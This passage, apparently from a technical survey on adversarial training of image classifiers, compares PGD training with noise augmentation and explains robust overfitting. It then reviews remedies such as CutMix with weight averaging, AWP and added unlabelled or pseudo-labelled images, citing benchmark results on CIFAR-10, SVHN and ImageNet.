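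log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

No search is necessary, and adversarial training becomes ordinary minimisation of this formula, provided that clipping to the pixel range plays no part.

Take the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, a weight of 0.01 on each and ε = 8/255. Then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the worst shift is 0.96. Uniform noise in the same ball has a standard deviation of ε/√3 per pixel. The contributions of different pixels are independent and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total shift is

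0.01 × (8/255)/√3 × √3,072 ≈ 0.010

The worst shift is 96 times as large. With equal weights, this ratio is √(3d) for d inputs, so it grows with image resolution and does not depend on ε.

Suppose the classifier is correct, with y(w·x + b) = 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The worst perturbation reverses the prediction and raises the loss to 0.95, while uniform noise raises the average loss by about 0.00001. Training on sampled noise would almost never include the perturbations an attacker uses. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among the noisy ones.

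The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, a common penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Weight decay adds its penalty to the loss, but here the term is inside the exponential, so its effect fades once the classifier is confidently right. If y(w·x + b) is 5 instead of 0.5, the worst perturbation adds only 0.01 to the loss. This difference mattered in practice when Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST. Training with adversarial perturbations of ε = 0.25 succeeded, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

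### How many random points a margin needs

More noise samples do not easily make up the difference. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, asked how many extra points would guarantee a margin, meaning a minimum distance between the training points and the decision boundary. For linearly separable data, they required every linear classifier that fits the augmented data to have this margin.

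Any method needs at least d + 1 extra points, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. That number can be enough to achieve the best possible margin, but only if the designer already knows the best boundary and places the points accordingly.

With random points the number explodes. Let each of M extra points be a training point plus noise of L2 length r in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − q, the guaranteed margin is no larger than

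r · √( 2 ln(M/q) / d )

For d = 3,072, M = 1,000,000 and q = 0.01, this is 0.11r. At best, a million noisy points guarantee protection against changes about a ninth as long as the noise. A margin of 0.5r would take more than 10¹⁶⁰ points. This is due to the same cancellation as in the linear calculation. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so the noise barely moves a point towards it.

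Much larger noise helps. Rajput and colleagues proved that if r is roughly √(d/ln M) times the best possible margin, then on the order of d² noisy copies of each image guarantee a fixed fraction of that margin. For CIFAR-10 images, d² is about nine million. The noise would have to be more than ten times as long as the perturbations it protects against. If it grows past roughly √d times the margin, probably no linear classifier can fit the augmented data. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, also relies on large random noise.

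They extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers that give the same label to everything between nearby training points of one class. Some data sets then require more than d + 1 points per training image, even when the points are well placed. For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this comes to about 154 million points.

These results concern the worst classifier that fits the data. Gradient descent may find a better one, so the results do not prove that noise training must fail. But the experiments with noise of the same size give little reason to expect it to work.

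### A penalty on the pixel gradient

Another way to look at adversarial training removes the perturbed images from the formula altogether. It uses the same linear approximation as a single PGD step, but over the whole ball. Under an L∞ limit, the FGSM perturbation then gives the highest loss. It raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, so

max over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇xL(θ, x, y)‖₁

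Under an L2 limit, the penalty is ε‖∇xL‖₂ instead. In this approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training on clean images plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the pixels.

The linear effect of random noise, by contrast, averages to zero because positive and negative changes cancel. The next term depends on the curvature of the loss and is proportional to ε². Rajput and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Bishop that training with noise amounts, on average, to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical smoothness penalty. Halving ε halves the adversarial penalty but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter, so noise has very little effect at small ε.

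The approximation is inexact even for the linear classifier with y(w·x + b) = 0.5. It gives a worst-case loss of 0.84, while the exact value is 0.95, because the logistic loss is curved. In a deep network the error can be much larger. In the earlier example with two interacting pixels, the formula gives an increase of 1.04, but the true maximum increase was 1.84, and FGSM lowered the loss by 0.24.

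Training can make this error worse. The penalty measures the slope only at the original image, so a network can reduce it by making the loss flat there while the loss still rises steeply elsewhere in the ball. FGSM training has the same weakness, which is consistent with FGSM-trained networks failing under PGD. Treating adversarial training as a gradient penalty works well when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, but training at 8/255 can quickly make the loss too nonlinear for this approximation.

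### Can data carry robustness?

If adversarial training is augmentation, it might be possible to store its benefit in a data set and train on that in the ordinary way. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tried something close to this. They proposed that images contain two kinds of pattern that predict the label. Robust features, such as pointed ears, still indicate the class after a small perturbation. A small perturbation can make non-robust features, like the single input in the example above, indicate another class.

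To test the idea, they built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. The network relies mostly on robust features, so mainly those should match the new label.

In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) trained networks on this data set without any adversarial perturbations. A ResNet-50 reached 84.75% clean accuracy, compared with 94.84% on the original data. When they mixed the two sets, accuracy under every PGD attack they tried rose with the share of robust images. With 90% robust images, clean accuracy was only about four points lower than with natural images alone. The benefit also appeared in other architectures, although Ilyas and colleagues had used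 a ResNet-50 to make the images.

Results are worse under stronger attacks. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) used a version of the data set made for L∞ robustness. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual limit, a small convolutional network kept 0.02% accuracy and AlexNet 0.98%. The networks did well only against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, because their extreme confidence made the loss's gradient vanish, an effect the paper calls "fake robustness".

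*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) attributes an earlier negative result of this kind to training without the usual crops and flips, which make a large difference. But its own networks had only limited AutoAttack robustness under L∞, and were less robust than the adversarially trained networks used to make the data. Training on a fixed data set can probably give some robustness against weaker attacks, but none of the work discussed here shows that it can replace the attack during training. Making the data set also requires an adversarially trained network.

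### AdvProp and clean accuracy

People normally use augmentation to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Training on adversarial images did this on MNIST in the earliest experiments. Szegedy and colleagues brought the test error of a small network below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% using dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM images to lower the error of a larger network from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

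On large photographs, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that the cause was a mismatch between the two kinds of image. They worked with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. These are their ImageNet results with PGD perturbations:

| Training | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B7 |
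|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Perturbed images only | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Perturbed images first, then clean ones | 81.5% | 84.8% |

The last row suggested that the larger network learns something useful from perturbed images if training ends on clean ones. But this fine-tuning may overwrite part of what the network has learned. AdvProp, the method Xie and colleagues proposed, trains on both kinds of image throughout.

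AdvProp sends clean images through the main batch normalisation layers and perturbed images through an auxiliary set, and shares all other weights between them. If a signal inside the network averaged 0 on clean images and 1 on perturbed ones, a shared normalisation layer would subtract 0.5, which is wrong for both. The auxiliary layers add about 0.5% to the number of parameters in B7 and are removed after training.

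AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet, and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified but difficult photographs. On images with noise, blur or weather effects, a standard error score fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. Smaller networks gained less, and those below B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet.

This is the best evidence for treating adversarial images as augmentation in the ordinary sense. They still differ from flips and crops, which need no separate normalisation because the network processes the results like normal photographs. The perturbations were small, with ε between 1/255 and 4/255, and the aim was clean accuracy, so the gains provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

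### Between the average and the worst case

Ordinary augmentation minimises an average loss, while adversarial training minimises a maximum loss. Probabilistic robustness, which lies between them, is the probability that the model's prediction for a given image stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for protecting against most perturbations instead of all of them, because worst-case training is overly conservative.

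One training method replaces the maximum loss with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of random perturbations. With 20 random perturbations and ρ = 0.1, it averages the two highest losses. At ρ = 1 it is ordinary noise training, and as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. But in high dimensions, even the worst of a few random samples is far from the worst perturbation in the ball.

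Another method, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points. It then trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, since removing that region should most reduce the share of harmful perturbations.

*PRBench* compares these methods across 229 models and seven data sets. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correct under uniform noise of the given size:

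| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

Models trained with PGD perform better under noise than models trained on noise, even at the noise size used in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness is a by-product of adversarial training, and suggest that separate methods for achieving it may have limited practical use.

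The noise columns exclude images that the model misclassifies without noise, which makes PGD training look better than it is. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all test images. At a noise size of 0.03, the noise-trained network gets about 93% of them right and the PGD-trained network about 84%. At 0.12, the noise-trained network gets about 66% right and the PGD-trained network about 80%. For someone who expects only slight random noise and no attacker, noise training is the better choice and takes a tenth of the time.

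The CVaR network had 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under an attack with the margin loss, so the first figure probably reflects poor gradients more than robustness.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) samples perturbations at random, favouring those that are close to the image and high in loss. It then weights each perturbed image in the batch in proportion to exp(−βL), so images with the highest loss count for less. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probability of a correct prediction under large noise (scale 0.2) was 80.62%, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. At a noise scale of 0.1, the two methods differed by only 0.27 points. Under a PGD attack, the new method's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training.

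It is unclear how much the weights help. With the paper's example value of β = 0.001, an image with a loss of 5 gets a weight less than half a percent lower than an image with a loss of 0.5. Removing the weights lowered the large-noise figure by about three points for a wide network on CIFAR-100, but made no difference for a ResNet-18 on the same data. The new sampling method seems to account for much of the gain over PGD training. The method gives up a good deal of resistance to attackers for a modest gain against random noise.

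### Where only the min-max view helps

Viewing PGD training as data augmentation explains why it fits easily into an ordinary training program, why it combines with crops and flips, and why perturbed images can improve clean accuracy. It also explains why training must generate new perturbations at every step, since the network learns little from images that no longer raise the loss.

Reading adversarial training as data augmentation does not explain why FGSM images are such poor training data. They are difficult, depend on the current weights, and are renewed at every step, so they meet every requirement of adaptive augmentation. The min-max formula does explain it, because it requires the highest loss in the ball, which FGSM often fails to come near. Training can widen that gap without raising the loss on FGSM images.

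Ordinary augmentation succeeds if the model does well on average on new images from the expected source, but a robust model has to be right at every point of the ball, including points that random sampling would almost never reach. Testing for robustness therefore requires a search, as training does. Rajput and colleagues call PGD training a form of adaptive augmentation, but they left the theoretical benefits of that view as an open problem.

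## Robust overfitting and what ordinary image augmentation does about it

PGD adversarial training overfits far more than ordinary training. After a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It happens even though PGD training makes new perturbed images at every step, usually on top of random crops and flips, and data augmentation normally reduces overfitting.

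### After the learning rate drops

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a WideResNet and tracked its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run.

The same thing happened on every data set they tried. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best epoch and averaged over the last five:

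| Data and norm | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), L∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ImageNet results came from further training of publicly released networks. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the robust accuracy curve but did not prevent the decline, and the peak was lower. Wider networks had better robust accuracy at both the best and the final epoch, but the gap between the two epochs remained. Robust overfitting is a gradual decline, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse that affects one-step training.

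The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the weights from the best epoch. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES under the same attack. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES train to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore came from the choice of when to stop training.

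Choosing the best epoch by its test accuracy uses data that should be reserved for the final evaluation. Rice and colleagues showed that this matters little in practice. A ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy when they chose the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images, and 53.3% when they chose it using the test set. Clean accuracy often keeps improving after robust accuracy peaks, so stopping early often gives up some clean accuracy.

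### Why new perturbations are not enough

The gap is unusually large. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and got 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. They put the gap in clean accuracy under ordinary training at less than 10 points.

However many variations PGD generates, each lies within 8/255 of one of the same 50,000 images, so a perturbed truck is still the same truck, in the same position and against the same background. Crops and flips change the picture much more, and adversarial training depends heavily on them. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that early-stopped WideResNet-28-10 networks reached 53.66% robust accuracy with padding and cropping, and 42.27% without any ordinary augmentation.

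Rice and colleagues tried two stronger forms of augmentation than cropping, Cutout and MixUp, on a ResNet-18. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, both below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. Combining them with early stopping added almost nothing. Two other groups also found that augmentation beyond padding and cropping did not help.

### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

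Padding and cropping adds four pixels to each side of a CIFAR-10 image and cuts out a random 32-by-32 square. The methods below usually come on top of such basic changes:

- **Cutout** covers a square at a random position with the average colour of the data set. The label stays the same.
- **MixUp** blends two images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and divides the label according to area.

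For MixUp, the new image and label are

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In CutMix, if a 16-by-16 patch from a picture of a dog replaces a quarter of a picture of a cat, the target becomes 75% cat and 25% dog.

Training applies these changes before the attack, as it does crops and flips. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried applying them after the attack, which worked significantly worse. A patch pasted over a finished adversarial example deletes the part of the perturbation beneath it, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

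### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation useful by combining it with weight averaging and testing the averaged network. They set the averaging factor to 0.999, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, or about ten epochs in their set-up. If robust accuracy is falling during that time, the average includes weights from progressively worse networks. They hypothesized that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays stable from one update to the next.

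MixUp and CutMix keep it stable, even though neither makes a single network more robust at its best. A CutMix network without weight averaging reached about 52.5%, roughly a point below padding and cropping. Averaging then added about five points to CutMix, but only 0.8 to padding and cropping. These are the results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, trained with the TRADES objective and weight averaging, and tested with AutoAttack's main attacks and a further targeted one:

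| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 55.46% |
| MixUp | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% |
| CutMix | 57.50% |
| CutMix and selected RandAugment operations | 58.09% |

RandAugment applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes. CutMix raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to about 86%. The robust accuracy of the largest network, a WideResNet-70-16, rose from 57.17% to 60.07%. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

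To see why weight averaging works, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run, which had almost the same robust accuracy but made different mistakes. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two got right. Combining such networks should cancel some of their errors. When they trained two CutMix networks separately and averaged their predictions, robust accuracy was 3.8 points higher than with one network. Averaging the weights of snapshots from a single run has a similar effect if the network is close to linear between them, which Rebuffi and colleagues assume.

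A further test varied the length of the average. For CutMix, a longer average was always better. For padding and cropping, the best factor was 0.9925, which covers only about the last 130 updates. With longer averages, the harm from including declining networks outweighed the benefit of their diversity. This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the test changed the averaging without changing the augmentation.

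The benefit of augmentation shrinks when more images are available. With 500,000 additional photographs, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of the larger network by 0.7 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) likewise found that elaborate augmentation helps little once training includes generated images.

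### How hard and how varied

MixUp worked best when one of the two images dominated the blend, and heavier blending steadily lowered robust accuracy. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust training needs images to keep low-level features such as edges and textures. A patch leaves these features intact outside it, while blending disturbs them across the whole image. In line with this, inverting the colours was the most harmful of the 15 RandAugment operations, with a loss of five to seven points.

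Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated two properties of augmentation, hardness and diversity. Hardness is the robust accuracy of a reference network on ordinary test images divided by its robust accuracy on augmented ones. If augmentation lowers the network's robust accuracy from 50% to 40%, the hardness is 1.25. Diversity is the variety of changes, which they adjusted through the number of operations, the positions affected and the range of strengths.

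As augmentations got harder, robust overfitting shrank, but the final accuracies went through roughly three phases. At first, some augmentations raised both clean and robust accuracy. Then clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising. Finally both fell, because the network fit the training images too poorly for the reduced overfitting to compensate. Greater diversity generally improved both accuracies. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found a similar benefit from diversity on data with very uneven class sizes, where most operations did not help on their own but choosing among them at random did.

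Li and Spratling built an augmentation scheme called IDBH (improved diversity and balanced hardness) from these findings. It applies a flip, a crop, a change of colour or shape, and a random erasure, each with its own probability. The crop, Cropshift, cuts out a random region and moves it to a random place in the frame. A search set the strengths of all four layers together. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging:

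| Augmentation | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | Narrow WideResNet, best | Narrow WideResNet, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, padding and cropping | 48.21% | 42.46% | 45.11% | 43.84% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 45.22% | 44.43% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 45.10% | 44.49% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 42.62% | 43.28% |
| IDBH | 50.74% | 49.99% | 46.15% | 45.65% |

IDBH is the only method here whose final network beats the early-stopped baseline on both architectures. AutoAugment helps the ResNet-18 but is too hard for the narrow network, which has much less capacity. The best Cutout square was also 20 pixels wide for the ResNet-18 and 8 for the narrow network. The "best" columns may slightly overstate performance because Li and Spratling used the test set to choose those epochs, but this does not affect the final columns.

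### Learned policies and consistency

The search for IDBH's settings took 412 hours on a modern graphics processor, because each candidate required a complete run of adversarial training. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, reduced this to nine hours by training a second network alongside the classifier. For each image, this policy network outputs the probabilities of different flips, crops, colour changes and erasures. It tries to maximise

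[L(x′ + δ) − L(x′)] − λ[L₀(x′) − L₀(x)]

The first bracket is the damage an attack does to the augmented image x′. The second is how much augmentation alone raises the loss L₀ of a fixed network trained on unaugmented images. The second bracket keeps the policy from choosing changes that make the picture unrecognisable. A separate term discourages very high or very low probabilities, which keeps the augmentation varied.

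AROID therefore makes ordinary augmentation adapt to the classifier, as PGD already does for perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it gave a WideResNet-34-10 55.91% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 55.29% for IDBH and 52.26% for padding and cropping. For a vision transformer, the figures were 51.25%, 49.63% and 46.72%. The gap between the best and final epochs of the WideResNet shrank from 5.6 points to 0.9. However, the adaptation may contribute little, since reusing the policies from an earlier run gave 55.61%, only 0.3 points less than learning them anew.

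Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, augment each image twice, attack both versions separately, and add a loss term that penalises differences between the two predictions. They compare predictions on attacked images because, they argue, the attacks show which classes the network confuses. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted the incorrect class to which it had given the highest probability on the clean image. When they instead penalised differences between predictions on the clean augmented versions, robust accuracy fell.

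A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment and this penalty finished at 48.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 40.43%. At the best epoch, the gain was only from 47.63% to 49.05%, so most of the benefit came from preventing the later decline. Tack and colleagues had reported that AutoAugment alone gained ten points at the end of training, but they measured this with PGD. Li and Spratling used AutoAttack and found that the final accuracy with AutoAugment alone was only half a point above the early-stopped baseline.

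### Too little data

One explanation is that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that this holds even for simple models of data. The best experimental evidence is that the decline disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images. Rice and colleagues tried the same kind of data and reached 59.8% robust accuracy at the best epoch, but it fluctuated so much that the average over the final epochs was 52.9%.

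The number of training images cannot fully explain robust overfitting. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing the images that a group of networks classified most confidently, and robust overfitting faded. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting also depends on ε. With the same number of training images, it is severe at 8/255 but much weaker at 2/255.

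### Sharp minima

Wu and colleagues measured how the robust loss changes when the weights move slightly in a random direction. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low nearby, and sharp if it rises quickly. They ran PGD again on each shifted network, because reusing the perturbations made for the original weights would underestimate the loss. The loss around the weights was flat until the best epoch, 103, then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. TRADES and training with extra data also gave flatter minima and smaller gaps.

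They then made flatness a goal of training. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most raises the loss on the batch. It computes the weight gradient there, then applies the update to the original weights. In Li and Spratling's comparison, AWP raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 42.46% to 49.95%. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP, IDBH and weight averaging reached 58.13%, with practically no decline from its best epoch.

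Flatness alone does not make a network robust. Of the networks Wu and colleagues compared, the early-stopped one had the flattest minimum but not the highest test robustness, because it had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Sharpness also describes the minimum that adversarial training reaches without explaining why training reaches it.

### Label noise made by the attack

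Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise. A perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, but training still treats the original label as certain. If perturbed cats should count as cats with a probability of only 90%, labelling all of them "cat" has the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong, and a large network can memorise those errors. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this noise, which for small ε grows with ε and is smaller for less ambiguous data. This matches the two patterns above, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about how the true class probabilities curve around each image.

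In their main experiment, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. Test accuracy still declined late in training when ε was 16/255. It did not decline when they used Gaussian noise instead, even at 80/255. Overfitting therefore does not require updating the attack as the network trains, and changing the pixels is not enough by itself to cause it.

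The label-noise explanation also predicts that very long training should eventually help, as it does in ordinary training with noisy labels. Dong and colleagues found that the robust test error of a WideResNet-28-5 fell again after 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues had trained for much less time and had seen only the rise in error.

Memorised noise could also explain why robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy does not. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), adding wrong labels to the training data raised the error under PGD much faster than the clean error. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images from the best epoch to the last. The images that lost robustness were still classified correctly without an attack, so the network had kept the useful features but lost its margin around those images.

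The three explanations are compatible. Limited data makes memorisation possible, uncertain labels give the network something harmful to memorise, and the result may be a sharp minimum. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), replacing hard labels with softer ones also flattened the minimum, which supports a link between uncertain labels and sharp minima. Augmentation could act on more than one cause, since CutMix both varies the images and softens the labels.

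### When overfitting is harmless

Overfitting is called benign when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) that this can also happen under adversarial training. In their model, every image consists of a few patches. One contains a fixed signal μ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise of size σ at right angles to the signal. The attacker can change each patch by an L2 distance of at most τ.

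If the signal is strong enough and τ is moderate, the robust training loss becomes nearly zero, and the robust test error is at most

exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²)

where C is a constant. The attacker can in effect shorten the signal by τ, and the error stays small as long as what remains is large compared with the noise. For small τ, the network learns to attend to the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. For larger τ, the attention weights hardly change from their uniform starting values, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. When τ is too large compared with the signal, the guarantee fails.

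This setting is far from practical training. The transformer has one attention layer and a fixed output layer, there are only two classes, and the attacker always finds the exact worst perturbation. The theorem also requires the dimension of each patch to exceed roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that means more than about 2.5 billion values per patch, but a whole image has only 3,072. Zhang and colleagues report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet that agree with their conditions. Their result shows that a model can fit perturbed training images perfectly and still be robust, but real images rarely separate into signal and noise as cleanly as the theorem assumes.

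## More training images: unlabelled, generated and at scale

A network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 can correctly classify all 50,000 training images under attack and still misclassify about half of the attacked test images. More training images might close this gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple model of image data, one training image can be enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with the number of pixels.

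### The Gaussian model

In this model, an image x is a list of d values, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average positive image is μ and the average negative image is −μ. Each image is its class average plus noise:

x = yμ + σg

Here the entries of g are independent standard normal noise, so σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. The length of μ is √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size, and σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). To learn a linear classifier from n images, one averages yᵢxᵢ over them and uses the average as the weights w.

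If d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of μ is 1 or −1, the noise in each value is six times as strong as the signal, but the signal adds up across the image. With a single training image, the score w·x of a new positive image averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

An L∞ attacker can lower that score by ε‖w‖₁, as with any linear classifier. The weights learned from one image are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 48,500. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by about 12,100, which is more than the average score, so robust accuracy is about 28%. Averaging over n training images divides the noise in w by √n, and five images are enough to bring the robust error below 1%.

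When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the average score stays above zero under attack only if n is more than roughly 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can grow like √d, the number of training images needed for robustness can too. With 100 million values per image and σ = 60, one training image is still enough for good clean accuracy, but robustness at the same ε takes about 170 images.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error of any classifier is close to one half. In the proof, they draw μ at random. The training images then give an estimate of μ whose entries are small, because the noise hides most of the signal. If no entry is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive image and add it to every negative one, without knowing which classifier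 is in use. Given only the training images, the two altered classes have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is +1 or −1, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and can be robust after training on one image. This may be why PGD-trained MNIST networks learn to threshold their input pixels. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding layer into an MNIST network, it needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

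CIFAR-10 images are not Gaussian, so these proofs do not show that the dataset is too small. Schmidt and colleagues found more direct evidence in SVHN, which has over 600,000 images of house numbers. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Photographs without labels

Labelling images by hand is expensive, but robustness mostly requires that predictions stay the same near each image, and a model can be trained for that without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, first tested this idea in the Gaussian model. They trained a classifier on a few labelled images, used it to assign "pseudo-labels" to many others, and averaged those as before. If 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, the average contains 0.8μ − 0.2μ = 0.6μ, which points in the same direction as μ, and the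 noise shrinks as the number of images grows. They proved that the method needs only a constant factor more images than learning from true labels, and no more labels than ordinary learning.

For CIFAR-10 they turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was selected. Their method, robust self-training, had four steps:

1. Train a network to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh category for everything else.
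2. For each class, take the 50,000 Tiny Images with the highest scores, leaving out any that are close to a test image.
3. Pseudo-label these 500,000 images with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10.
4. Train a new network with the TRADES objective on the original and pseudo-labelled images together.

A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had 89.7% clean accuracy, and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack Carmon and colleagues tried. The published TRADES network had 84.9% and 55.4%. They attribute the seven-point gain in robustness to the added images. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the added images help adversarial training but cannot replace it.

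On SVHN, pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images to 86.0% with 531,000 additional pseudo-labelled images, and to 86.4% when those additional images had their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a concurrent study, found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

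Returns diminished quickly on CIFAR-10, where the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues caution, however, that imperfectly tuned settings make the trend hard to judge. Larger networks also benefited from extra data. The 2020 RobustBench leaderboard lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks, one with 65.87% robust accuracy using additional data and one with 57.14% without it.

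### From generator to minibatch

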